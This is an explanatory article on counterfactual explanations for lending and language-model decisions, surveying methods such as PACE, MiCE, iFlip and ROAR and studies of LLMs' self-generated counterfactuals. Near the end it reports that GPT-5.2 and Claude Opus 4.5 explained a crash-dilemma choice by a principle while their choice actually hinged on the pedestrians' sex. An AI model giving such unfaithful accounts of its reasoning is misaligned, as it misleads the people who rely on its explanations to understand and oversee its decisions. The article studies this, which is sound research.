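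For the 30-year-old applicant, one action might be to work for another year. Suppose the causal model assumes that this adds a year to her time in work, a year to her age and £1,000 to her income. With the age penalty of 0.2, each year then adds 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 points to her score. Her score would be −0.2 after two years and 0.2 after three, so the search would return three more years of work. This counts as one kind of action, although it changes three entries on the form.

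The advice depends on the assumption about her pay. If her employer gives her no raise, she will score −0.1 after three years and the lender will refuse her again. Nobody can check that assumption by rerunning the lender's model, because the model contains no information about how employers set pay.

Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because they thought companies would find it extremely difficult to build an accurate one for factors such as age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and to explain it to the public. That is a fair objection to requiring a full causal model, but some effects need hardly any research. For example, a lender that gives advice about years in work should account for applicants getting older as they gain those years.

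### Writing the rules by hand

A lender could also write down which changes it considers possible. In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) do this for a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Their rules keep age and sex fixed. Education can move one level up or down, occupation can change only between listed pairs of jobs, and weekly hours can change by 5 or 10. Their method lists the changes the rules allow, starting with changes to a single factor, and runs the model on each.

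They compared it with other methods on 1,000 people. DiCE ran on its official software, while the methods marked "style" are simplified imitations:

| Method | People for whom it found a flip | Flips that obey the rules | Factors changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACE | 24% | 100% | 1.24 |
| VCNet-style (a network that generates counterfactuals) | 33% | 45% | 1.37 |
| C-CHVAE-style | 53% | 17% | 1.53 |
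| DiCE | 74% | 4% | 1.95 |
| Random changes | 78% | 3% | 1.67 |
| Wachter-style penalty search | 13% | 1% | 1.02 |

PACE's 100% is guaranteed, since it only tries changes that follow the rules. Multiplying the two percentages gives a more informative figure, the share of all people who received a permitted flip. This is 24% for PACE, about 15% for the VCNet-style method and 3% for DiCE.

Iakovets and colleagues then ran a fairer test on 200 people, comparing PACE with a random search that drew only permitted changes. Both found flips for 29.5% of people. So the benefit came from writing down the rules, and the logic software that searched them added nothing. The software did help when they loosened the rules, which left about 700 permitted alternatives per person. Checking every alternative found flips for 77% of people, while 80 random tries found them for 67%.

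They also checked plausibility without relying on the rules, by measuring the average distance from each counterfactual to its five nearest training examples. It was 0.354 for PACE and 0.944 for the unrestricted search. This supports the rules, although the two averages probably cover different people, since PACE found flips for far fewer.

The rules have gaps. They let someone with a master's degree go back to having only a bachelor's, and they let someone gain a master's without getting older. PACE would count both changes as fully plausible. When a lender claims that all its counterfactuals are plausible, people should ask to see the rules.

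Strict rules have one advantage. If PACE has tried every permitted change and none flips the decision, the lender can tell the applicant that none of them would have been enough. That is disappointing, but more useful to her than suggesting a change she can't make, such as being three years younger.

### What a plausibility filter hides

The counterfactual that makes the 20-year-old applicant 17 is useless as advice but valuable to the people who maintain the model, because it shows that the model approves minors. If a clerk mistypes a date of birth, the lender may approve someone it should have refused. A minimum age of 18 in the search would hide this problem, and so would a strong enough penalty for unusual inputs. FACE couldn't return a 17-year-old, because there are none in the data.

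A filter based on past data can also hide discrimination. Suppose nearly all the nurses in the lender's data are women, and a female nurse who was refused a loan would have got it if the form had recorded her as a man. Because male nurses are rare in the data, the filter penalizes that counterfactual as implausible, and the search may report a higher income instead. Wachter and colleagues stress that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged doesn't prove race was irrelevant. The same is true of sex, and the filter makes it more likely that the search will leave sex unchanged.

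Causal models can also make it harder to check the data. Wachter and colleagues want people to use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their records. If a clerk typed an applicant's income as £30,000 instead of £40,000, correcting the error changes only the income. A search that also adjusts the applicant's age and job, because a real raise takes time, would not show whether that correction alone changes the decision.

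Some flips are plausible and still reveal a fault. Freiesleben imagines a bank whose form asks how many pets an applicant has. If two more pets would get her the loan, every value on the form is still ordinary, so no plausibility filter would reject the change. She could claim two pets she doesn't have, since the bank probably won't check.

How much an implausible flip matters depends on whether such an input could reach the model. Someone might mistype a value, an unusual applicant might submit it, or someone might gain by sending it. In another of Freiesleben's examples, a postal service uses software to read handwritten digits and pays the sender €5 for each letter it misdirects. An attacker finds that a few stray dots make the software read a 0 as a 5. Hardly anyone would write a zero like that by accident, but the payment gives people a reason to. The trick might still fail on paper,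 because poor printing or a different camera angle changes the image the software receives. The postal service should print the altered digit and scan it before deciding how urgent the fault is.

The lender can also avoid this conflict by running one search to check the model and another to advise applicants, as long as it keeps the results the filters remove and has someone check how each of those inputs could get into the system.

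## How well does the method work on language models?

A language model can read a loan application written as a letter instead of a form. Someone looking for a counterfactual can still change the letter, rerun the model and see whether the decision flips, but deciding what to change is much harder than with a form.

### What changes when the input is text

Bisection can't be applied directly to words, because they don't have a midpoint the way incomes of £30,000 and £60,000 do. For example, nobody knows whether "watchable" is halfway between "dull" and "engaging" for the model. To use bisection on text, the searcher has to halve something else, such as the share of words that change.

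There are also far more possible changes. In a 200-word letter, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10 million ways to replace one word and about 50 trillion ways to replace two. Nearly all of them produce nonsense. SEDC keeps the number down by only deleting words, which suits classifiers that just count words. But deleting "not" from "I have not missed a payment" reverses its meaning, and deleting "missed" leaves a sentence that is barely grammatical. If a language model changes its decision after an edit like the second one, the cause may be the broken grammar.

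Wording can affect a model's decision even when the facts stay the same. Suppose an applicant's letter says "I earn £30,000", and the searcher changes this to "I earn a healthy £40,000". If the decision flips, either the figure or the word "healthy" could be responsible. The searcher can find out with two more queries, one on "I earn a healthy £30,000" and one on "I earn £40,000". An edit that rewrites half a paragraph may contain dozens of such changes to separate.

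### Masking words and refilling the gaps

One early solution was to have another model rewrite the text. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used this approach to explain classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's. They first trained the rewriting model, called the editor, on texts with known labels. They hid the 20% to 55% of words that most affected the classifier's score for the label, wrote the label in front of the text, and trained the editor to restore the hidden words. This taught the editor which words go with which label.

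To find a counterfactual, MiCE puts the other label in front and works like this:

1. Hide the most influential words in the original text and have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways.
2. Run the classifier on all 15 versions.
3. If one of them flips the output, hide a smaller share of the words. Otherwise hide a larger share. The search bisects between 0% and 55% and stops after four steps, which narrows the share to within about 3.4 percentage points.
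4. If nothing has flipped the output, keep the three most promising texts and edit those, for up to three rounds in total.

In one reading test, a classifier had to predict how Ann would travel to a friend's home. The friend had written that she and her husband would meet Ann "at the train station", and the classifier answered "by train". MiCE replaced "at the train station" with "at your home on foot", and "our town is small" with "our house is small". The classifier then answered "on foot".

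MiCE flipped the output for all the film reviews in the tests, changing 17% of the words on average. It flipped the output for 99.2% of newsgroup posts, changing an average of 26% of the words, and for 91.5% of reading questions, changing 33%. Without the label in front of the input, MiCE still flipped the output for 99.4% of the film reviews, but it changed 37% of the words, more than twice as many.

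Bisection is less reliable here than on incomes. Each share of hidden words gets only 15 random fillings, so a share may fail by chance. Hiding more words doesn't always help, because the editor sometimes produces incoherent text when the gaps are large. MiCE also doesn't check whether every part of its edit is necessary. In Ann's letter, "at the train station on foot" might have been enough, and one more query would have shown whether it was.

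MiCE also needs the classifier's gradients to choose which words to hide, so a bank can't use it on a model it rents from another company.

### Revising after a failed attempt

Current language models can write the edits without special training. A single attempt often fails, though, so Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, put the model in a loop, which they call iFlip:

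1. Give the language model the original text, its label and the label wanted, and have it write an edited version.
2. Run the model to be explained on the edited text. If it returns the label wanted, stop.
3. Otherwise, show the language model its failed edit along with some feedback, and have it try again, up to a fixed number of times.

The feedback can be the explained model's confidence in its answer, a list of influential words from a method such as SHAP or LIME, or a critique written by the language model itself. The models Wang and colleagues explained this way were again small classifiers, mainly BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa. Their results therefore measure how well language models write counterfactuals for another model.

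On average, iFlip flipped the output 78.8% more often than three earlier methods that use language models, and its edited texts were 4.95% less similar to the originals than theirs were. Both figures are relative changes averaged over very different tasks. On news articles, with the model Qwen3-32B writing the edits, the flip rate was 16% for a simple one-attempt method and 73% for iFlip with written critiques. Similarity was 0.86 for the simple method and 0.54 for iFlip, on a scale where 1 means the same text. That is a large drop, but the comparison is a little unfair to iFlip because edits too small to flip the output get high similarity scores.

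The flip rate also counts any change of label as a success, even if the new label isn't the intended one. For example, it counts an edit meant to change a sports article's label to business news even if the classifier labels the result world news.

Most of the improvement seems to come from checking and trying again, whatever the feedback. These are the flip rates with the smallest of the three editors, OLMo2-7B:

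| Method | Film reviews | News articles | Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | Sentence pairs, second sentence edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt (an earlier method, FIZLE) | 59% | 31% | 31% | 40% |
| Repeated attempts, no feedback | 96% | 74% | 51% | 78% |
| Repeated attempts, randomly chosen words as feedback | 97% | 79% | 67% | 76% |
| Repeated attempts, written critique | 98% | 74% | 64% | 77% |

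For the sentence pairs, the classifier labels the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or neither. Pointing the editor to randomly chosen words worked better than a written critique on two of the four tasks and almost as well on the others. The critiques also take much longer to produce. Someone who can see only the classifier's labels can still use the method in the second row of the table.

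Stopping at the first flip is important too. When Wang and colleagues let the editor keep revising, it sometimes undid earlier flips. But stopping there means iFlip doesn't search for a smaller change that would also flip the decision, so its result, though valid, may not be close to minimal.

### Asking the model about its own decision

It would be much simpler to ask the model that made the decision. If a model rates a patient at high risk of heart disease, a clinician could ask it what would have to be different for the rating to change. The model might answer that it would have said "low risk" if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. This answer is called a self-generated counterfactual. It takes one query and no search software, but the model doesn't run itself on the altered input, so the answer is only a prediction of what it would do.

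In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested such predictions on seven models and six sets of texts. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly worked out that a box of sweets and brownies weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, not 25, and when the model solved it in a new conversation, it answered 26.

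On mathematics problems like this one, most models' counterfactuals were valid less than 10% of the time. The task is harder than flipping a yes-or-no decision, because the new answer has to be one particular number. On most of the other tasks, more than half of the counterfactuals were valid, although the rates varied widely.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that the result depends on whether the earlier conversation is still in the model's context. On questions about people's incomes, 67% of Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals were valid when tested in a new conversation. When the same texts were tested with the model's original answer and the request for a counterfactual still in context, 99% were valid, presumably because the conversation showed which answer the model was supposed to give. But on a set of everyday decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, the same model's validity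 fell from 90% to 77% when the conversation was kept in context.

### Testing against the true smallest change

With ordinary text, nobody can say how much larger a counterfactual is than it needs to be, because nobody can try all the alternatives. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, got around this by using questions with so few possible inputs that they could run the models on every one:

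| Question | Factors | Possible inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age, education | 80 × 24 = 1,920 |
| Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 20 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 11 × 2 × 8 × 11 = 1,936 |

They put each input into a short text and recorded every model's answer, which gave them a complete map of each model's decision boundary. The answers didn't need to be correct, because the counterfactuals were supposed to explain the model. They then asked each model to revise each input so that its answer would flip, and looked up the revised input in that model's recorded answers.

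They did this with two requests, one for any revision that would flip the answer and one for the smallest such revision, with an explanation of how to measure it. The distance function works like MOC's measure of size. It divides the change in each factor by that factor's range, then averages the results. House areas, for example, range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so taking 500 square feet off a house is a change of 500 ÷ 9,500, or 0.053 of the range. If nothing else changes, averaging over the four factors gives a distance of 0.013. Removing one of five bedrooms is a larger change, with a distance of 0.063.

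The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. These are the averages over all seven, where the overshoot is how much further a valid counterfactual went than the smallest change:

| Question | Request | Valid | Overshoot | Exactly the smallest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | Any flip | 97% | 0.13 | 9% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
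| House price | Any flip | 96% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House price | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | Any flip | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When asked for any change that would flip their decision, the models nearly always produced one, but they changed the input much more than necessary. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Like an income of £10 million for the refused applicant, this answer is valid but shows almost nothing about where the boundary lies.

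When the models were asked for the smallest change, they usually stopped before reaching the boundary. On the income question, average validity fell from 97.14% when any flip would do to 36.30%. Across all three questions, they found the exact smallest change in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.89%. The small overshoots in these rows are less impressive than they look because they cover only valid counterfactuals. A tiny edit is more likely to be valid if the original input was already close to the boundary.

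These failures are worse than the overshoots because the explanations are false. A patient told that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the result may work towards a target that makes no difference.

A plain search would have done better than any of the models. The 1,936 queries that Mayne and colleagues used to draw the map also gave them the smallest change that flips the decision for every input. At $0.008 a query, the price worked out earlier for a short loan application, those queries would cost about $15.

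Real applications have more factors, too many to map this way. Mayne and colleagues expect self-generated counterfactuals to be even less reliable in those settings. That seems likely when the model has to find the smallest change, though the experiments don't test it.

### Why the models miss

If a model's answers changed with every rewording of the question, there would be no definite boundary to find. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the income question and ran Llama 3.3 70B on all of them. The answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 versions. So unstable answers could account for at most 8.6% of these failures. But a search for the smallest change that flips the answer ends in that narrow band, where the wording of the question can decide the result.

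Rewording the request for a counterfactual made little difference. Llama produced similar results across twenty versions of each request, and no version led to counterfactuals that were both valid and close to the smallest change that would flip the decision. Choosing words at random, at a temperature of 1, didn't change this result.

Difficulty working out distances could be part of the problem for the models without step-by-step reasoning. When they had to pick the nearest of four houses, they chose correctly 58% to 72% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But the two DeepSeek models and o3, which reason before they answer, chose correctly 98% to 100% of the time and still failed to find the smallest change in most cases.

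Llama showed the same pattern with three other distance functions, and its validity fell from 100% to about 12% with each. According to the paper's caption, these results are for house prices, but the row for the original distance function repeats Llama's figures for income, so it is unclear which question the comparison used.

Mayne and colleagues think the main obstacle is self-prediction. To find the smallest change without running any queries, a model has to predict its own answer to an input it hasn't received. They read 30 of the reasoning texts that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering the house price question, and the model didn't explicitly try to predict its own answer in any of them. It reasoned about what makes houses expensive, or referred to the boundary of some other model that it couldn't examine.

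They then gave it a procedure with six steps:

1. Propose a revised house.
2. Imagine receiving it in a new conversation, and predict the answer.
3. Check whether that answer differs from the original one.
4. If it does, try something closer to the original house. If it doesn't, try something further away.
5. Repeat this for at least five different houses.
6. Choose the closest house that was predicted to flip the answer.

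This resembles an ordinary search, except that the model predicts the result of each query. DeepSeek-R1 followed the steps, but validity rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%, and the average overshoot grew from 0.025 to 0.033. In one case it started with a five-bedroom, 10,000-square-foot house and predicted that removing 500 square feet would probably bring the price below $1.5 million, on the grounds that smaller houses generally cost less. Mayne and colleagues report that such predictions were often wrong, but they didn't measure how often.

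They suggest that this results from training. Models learn to predict text about the world and to solve problems, but the usual training doesn't reward them for predicting what they would answer in another conversation. If that is right, better instructions won't help much, but training on this task might.

### Do larger models do better?

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They asked ten models to make a minimal edit to a text so that their own answer would change, then ran each model on its edited text. The models had to say whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence follows from another. These are the shares of edits that flipped the answer with the simplest of three prompts:

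| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3 | 1 | 3% | 22% |
| LLaMA-3 | 3 | 44% | 21% |
| LLaMA-3 | 8 | 80% | 65% |
| LLaMA-3 | 70 | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1.5 | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 | 94% | 94% |

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, averaged over both tasks, both model families and all three prompts.

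The gains behind that average level off as the models get larger. On film reviews, the LLaMA models gained 77 points over the three doublings from 1 to 8 billion parameters, but less than 3 points over the next three doublings. Among the Qwen models, going from 32 to 72 billion parameters made hardly any difference. The trend can't continue for long anyway, since the best models already flip their answer 95% of the time.

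Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's general ability and its results, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters, so they mostly tested sizes at which the results in the table have leveled off. When their models could propose any change that flipped the decision, most models succeeded more than 90% of the time, much like the largest models in the table. The two studies therefore agree fairly well on models' ability to produce a flip at all.

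The two studies differ on small changes, largely because their tasks differ. Kalyvas and colleagues also asked for minimal edits, but even a minimal edit to a review can go far past the decision boundary. Changing "dull" to "engaging" replaces only one word, yet it probably has this effect. With numerical inputs such as ages or floor areas, a model can stop just short of the boundary, and the models that Mayne and colleagues tested usually did.

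Studies also differ in what they measure. Kalyvas and colleagues compared each edited text with the original and found that most edits were fairly small. They didn't know the smallest edit that would have flipped the answer, and they warn against concluding that the models found it.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, which appears to contradict both studies, but larger models did better in some of their own results. On the everyday decisions, 33% of counterfactuals were valid for Llama's 8-billion-parameter model and 90% for the 70-billion one. Gemma's rate rose from 37% to 84% between its small and medium models, and only Mistral's fell, from 86% to 84%.

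### Edits that look right to people

Kalyvas and colleagues measured the share of a model's edits that fell on words people had marked as justifying the correct label. Larger models did better on this too, but even for the best models, only about 60% of edits fell on the marked words.

One prompt had the model list the words that had caused its answer, then change only those. This prompt gave the highest share of edits on marked words in 15 of the 20 combinations of task and model. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it makes explanations look more human but makes them less faithful, because the edits flip the answer less often.

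Their results support this only for some models. When the 32-billion-parameter Qwen edited film reviews, the share of edits on marked words rose from 43% to 60%, but the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. The flip rate also fell for the 14- and 72-billion-parameter models with this prompt. But averaged over all 20 combinations, the flip rate was 63% with the list of words, 62% with the simplest prompt, and 65% when the original question and answer stayed in view while the model wrote the edit.

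Even so, the Qwen result is a good reason not to judge a counterfactual by how sensible it looks. A person reading the edited reviews would probably have preferred the kind that more often failed to flip the model's answer.

A counterfactual can also be valid when the original answer was wrong. In the paper's sample exchange, the model wrongly answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside". Changing "animal" to "cat" flips the answer to "no", so the counterfactual is valid. It suggests that the first answer relied on the assumption that the animal was a dog.

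### Newer models

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested self-generated counterfactuals on models released in 2026. Kalyvas and colleagues used models older than their study, and the most recent model Mayne and colleagues tested, o3, dates from April 2025. Newer models may do better, so the percentages above may not apply to them.

The closest evidence on later models comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They didn't ask for counterfactuals. Each model answered a question, for example about a patient's heart disease, and explained its answer in ordinary words. Other models then had to predict its answer for a similar case, which differed in one or two factors, both with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement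 that the explanation delivers:

> (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. So their explanations help predict how the models would answer other inputs, but most of the wrong predictions remain wrong.

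Some of this information seems to come from the models' knowledge of themselves, because the score fell by 2 to 4 percentage points when the researchers swapped a model's explanation for one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The drop was small, so the other model's explanation was nearly as useful. Scores rose with model size among the Qwen models, which ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend with size among the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

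Between 5% and 15% of explanations were what the paper calls highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. One of these came from GPT-5.2, which had to decide whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it was following the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

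Anyone who had read only the model's explanation would have thought the pedestrians' sex was irrelevant. But swapping their sex and rerunning the model was enough to flip the decision, so the counterfactual is a better explanation than the one the model wrote.

### From a proposal to a verified counterfactual

A proposal from the model can still save some work. Suppose the invented lender replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and gives £45,000 as an income that would have been enough. To check this, the lender should submit her application in a new conversation with only the income changed to £45,000, because the model may repeat its earlier claim if the first conversation is still in view. The lender also needs several runs if the model's answers vary.

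If the model refuses the application at £45,000, the explanation was false, and the lender can show the model the failed attempt and ask for another, as iFlip does. If the model approves it, the counterfactual is valid, and the lender can bisect between £30,000 and £45,000 to look for a smaller raise. It makes sense to ask the model for any change that flips the decision, because bisection can reduce a change that is larger than necessary, while a change that is too small to flip the decision is little more useful than the original application.

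A model with access to the right software could run these queries on a copy of itself. It would then find its counterfactual by searching, and the result would be as reliable as the queries.

Edits to text are harder to trim to the necessary changes. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", and the model's answer changes from negative to positive. The edit replaces three phrases, so testing the six possible partial edits would show which replacements are needed. But some partial edits read oddly, such as one that says the movie was engaging but failed to engage the audience, and a flip on one of those would be hard to interpret.

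None of the six would reveal a smaller edit of a different kind, such as putting "I loved it, although" in front of the original review. That adds four words, while the model's edit takes seven word changes. This smaller edit might well flip the answer too, but the searcher would have to think of trying it.

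## Can people rely on a reported counterfactual?

Suppose the lender reruns its model with the applicant's income changed to £40,000, gets an approval, and tells her that this income would have been enough. The statement is true but can mislead her.

### What a true flip leaves out

The statement applies only to her own application. A friend with two years in work would need to earn £50,000, and one with eight years would need only £20,000. She can't tell from the statement how heavily the lender weighs income compared with factors it leaves out, or whether earning more would make her more likely to repay.

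In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that the usefulness of such explanations rests on four assumptions:

- A change on the form corresponds to something the person can do.
- The training data show how changes in different factors compare.
- The factors matter only for this decision.
- The model stays the same over time, is monotonic and has only two outcomes.

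The second assumption raises the problem of choosing a distance function. The first can fail even when the counterfactual looks easy to act on. An applicant who hears only about income may look for a better-paid job. If the lender counts years with the current employer, instead of all years in work, a new job at £40,000 resets her four years to zero. Her score is then −2, worse than the −1 that led to the refusal. The lender didn't mention years because they didn't have to change, but her approval depended on them staying the same. The lender should also have told her which factors she mustn't let get worse.

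The third assumption fails for someone who wants to change jobs for better health insurance but stays because a lender told her she needs more years with her employer. A raise would help her with much more than the loan, so it may be worth pursuing even if the lender's distance function ranks it as the larger change.

If the model isn't monotonic, an applicant who goes beyond the suggested change can still be refused. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their current job over those who have spent five or more. Someone who hears that two years would be enough might wait five to be safe, and the lender would refuse her again.

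Lenders also set interest rates. Suppose the invented lender charges 15% on scores from 0 up to 1 and 8% on scores of 1 or more. With 4 years in work, the applicant would pay 15% if she earned £40,000 and 8% if she earned £50,000. If the lender tells her only about £40,000, she may never learn that the lower rate exists, and the lender earns more.

These objections have partial answers. Causal models can account for some side effects of a change, asking people about their preferences can show which changes suit them, and a lender can constrain its model so that extra income never counts against anyone. But Barocas and colleagues point out that to give truly personal advice, the lender would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, so she would have to give up privacy to gain control. People accept this loss of privacy with lawyers, who have a legal duty to act in their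 clients' interests. The paper suggests exploring a similar duty for organisations that explain their decisions. For interest rates, letting the applicant name the rate she wants would probably be enough.

### When two reasons are each enough

A decision is overdetermined if it has two or more reasons, each of which would have been enough alone. Suppose another lender refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, and also anyone whose debts exceed half their income. An applicant fails both tests:

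| Missed payment | Debts over half of income | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes (original input) | yes | refuse |
| no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | approve |

Changing either factor alone doesn't flip the decision, so someone who tests one factor at a time would conclude that neither mattered, although together they are the whole reason for the refusal. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been refused even without the missed payment. But if she pays off her debts and applies again within the year, the missed payment will be enough for the lender to refuse her again.

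With five such reasons, all 30 smaller combinations of changes fail, and only changing all five works.

Overdetermination matters most in tests for discrimination. Suppose a model refuses everyone from one ethnic group and also everyone who earns less than £25,000. A woman from that group earns £20,000. Rerunning her application with only her ethnic group changed gives another refusal, so a court might conclude that the model ignores ethnicity. A proper test would first raise the income on the form to, say, £50,000 and then run the model with each ethnic group. Even then, getting the same decision for every group wouldn't prove that the model doesn't discriminate.

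### Why the smallest change is fragile

The smallest change that flips a decision takes the applicant only just past the decision boundary, so a small shortfall or a small change to the model can put her back on the wrong side. If her raise brings her to £39,900 instead of £40,000, the lender refuses her. It also refuses her at £40,000 if it has since retrained its model and the weight on income has fallen from 0.1 to 0.098. An income of £45,000 would still be enough unless the weight fell below about 0.089.

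*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes robustness to imperfect execution of the suggested change from robustness to changes in the model. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) is an early study of robustness to model change. It shows theoretically that the less effort a suggested change takes, the more likely a new model is to undo its effect.

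In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) measured how often counterfactuals fail after the model changes. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets, generated counterfactuals for up to 250 inputs per network, and ran each counterfactual on 200 changed versions of its network. Some versions were trained on resampled, extra or partly mislabelled data, while others had new random starting weights, a different architecture or slightly altered weights.

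Counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' penalty search stayed valid on 68% of the changed models for the breast cancer data, 60% for wine quality, 59% for diabetes and 52% for homeowners' credit applications. A rate near half makes sense for inputs so close to the boundary, because if retraining shifts the boundary slightly in a random direction, about half of them end up on the wrong side.

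Retraining can invalidate many counterfactuals even when it changes few of the model's predictions. New random starting weights changed fewer than 5% of predictions on the test data, averaged over the four datasets, but invalidated half of the penalty search's counterfactuals on the breast cancer data. Most real inputs lie further from the decision boundary than these counterfactuals do, so a lender could retrain its model, see that nearly all its decisions stayed the same, and not realise that half of its advice to refused applicants had stopped working.

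### Adding a safety margin

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, propose a method called ROAR, which looks for a counterfactual that would survive the worst of a range of changes to the model. It minimises

> penalty for missing approval under the worst allowed change to the weights + λ × d(x, x′)

Unlike in the earlier penalty search, λ here multiplies the distance, so a higher λ favours smaller changes. The search alternates between attacking the candidate and repairing it:

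1. Start from the original input.
2. Find the allowed change to the model's weights that makes approval of the current candidate least likely.
3. Move the candidate a small step in the direction that lowers the whole expression under those weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the result stops improving.

Suppose each of the invented lender's weights might fall by up to 10%. In the worst case, income counts for 0.09 points per £1,000 and each year in work for 0.45. The applicant would need an income of about £46,700 instead of £40,000, or 7.3 years in work instead of 6. Either way, the change she has to make is two thirds larger, because the lower weights also reduce the points she gets for the income and years she already has.

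Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three real shifts in data. A set of German credit records had a corrected second edition, a set of small-business loans in California spanned the years 1989 to 2012, and a set of student records came from two schools. They generated counterfactuals for a model trained on the initial data and then ran them on a model trained on the shifted data. Cost here is the sum of the changes:

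| Data and model | Penalty search: cost | Penalty search: still valid | ROAR: cost | ROAR: still valid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit, logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 94% |
| Credit, neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 72% |
| Business loans, logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 98% |
| Business loans, neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 97% |
| Students, logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 67% |
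| Students, neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 97% |

ROAR's counterfactuals survived much more often in every row. But its changes were more than three times as large as the penalty search's on the credit data, and twice as large for the neural network on the student data. Upadhyay and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that ROAR doesn't substantially increase the size of the changes.

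In the third row, ROAR's changes were more likely to stay valid, and they were also smaller, but only because the penalty search did badly at finding small changes there. The integer programming method of Ustun and colleagues came closest to the smallest change for the same model, with an average cost of 1.50, but only 16% of its changes stayed valid, the lowest share of any method on those loans.

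For neural networks, ROAR uses LIME to fit a linear formula around the input and then protects against changes to that formula's weights. If the formula fits badly, the counterfactual may not work even on the current model. This happened with 22% of ROAR's counterfactuals for the neural network on credit data.

Newer methods set the margin in other ways. RobX queries the model on 1,000 slightly altered copies of a candidate and accepts the candidate only if their average score minus the standard deviation is high enough. Otherwise it moves the candidate towards a real example that passes this test. BetaRCE trains 32 models on resampled data and looks for a counterfactual that very probably works on any such model. RNCE proves that a counterfactual still works after any change to the network's weights within a small range, while APΔS tests it with randomly altered weights. The survey *Trustworthy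 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also describes work by Forel and colleagues on probabilistic guarantees for random forests.

Kostrzewa and Zięba compared several of these methods. On the homeowners' credit data, the middle column gives the share of requests that led to a counterfactual which was valid at first and stayed valid, averaged over the changed models:

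| Method | Valid before and after | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty search | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest real example | 83% | 0.86 |
| ROAR | 86% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | 94% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 98% | 0.92 |
| RNCE | 99% | 0.95 |
| RobX | 100% | 0.96 |

Near-certainty required changes about twice as large as those from the penalty search, but ROAR achieved most of the improvement with changes only 10% larger. APΔS did even better, with smaller changes than the penalty search. It would be the obvious choice if it worked this well everywhere.

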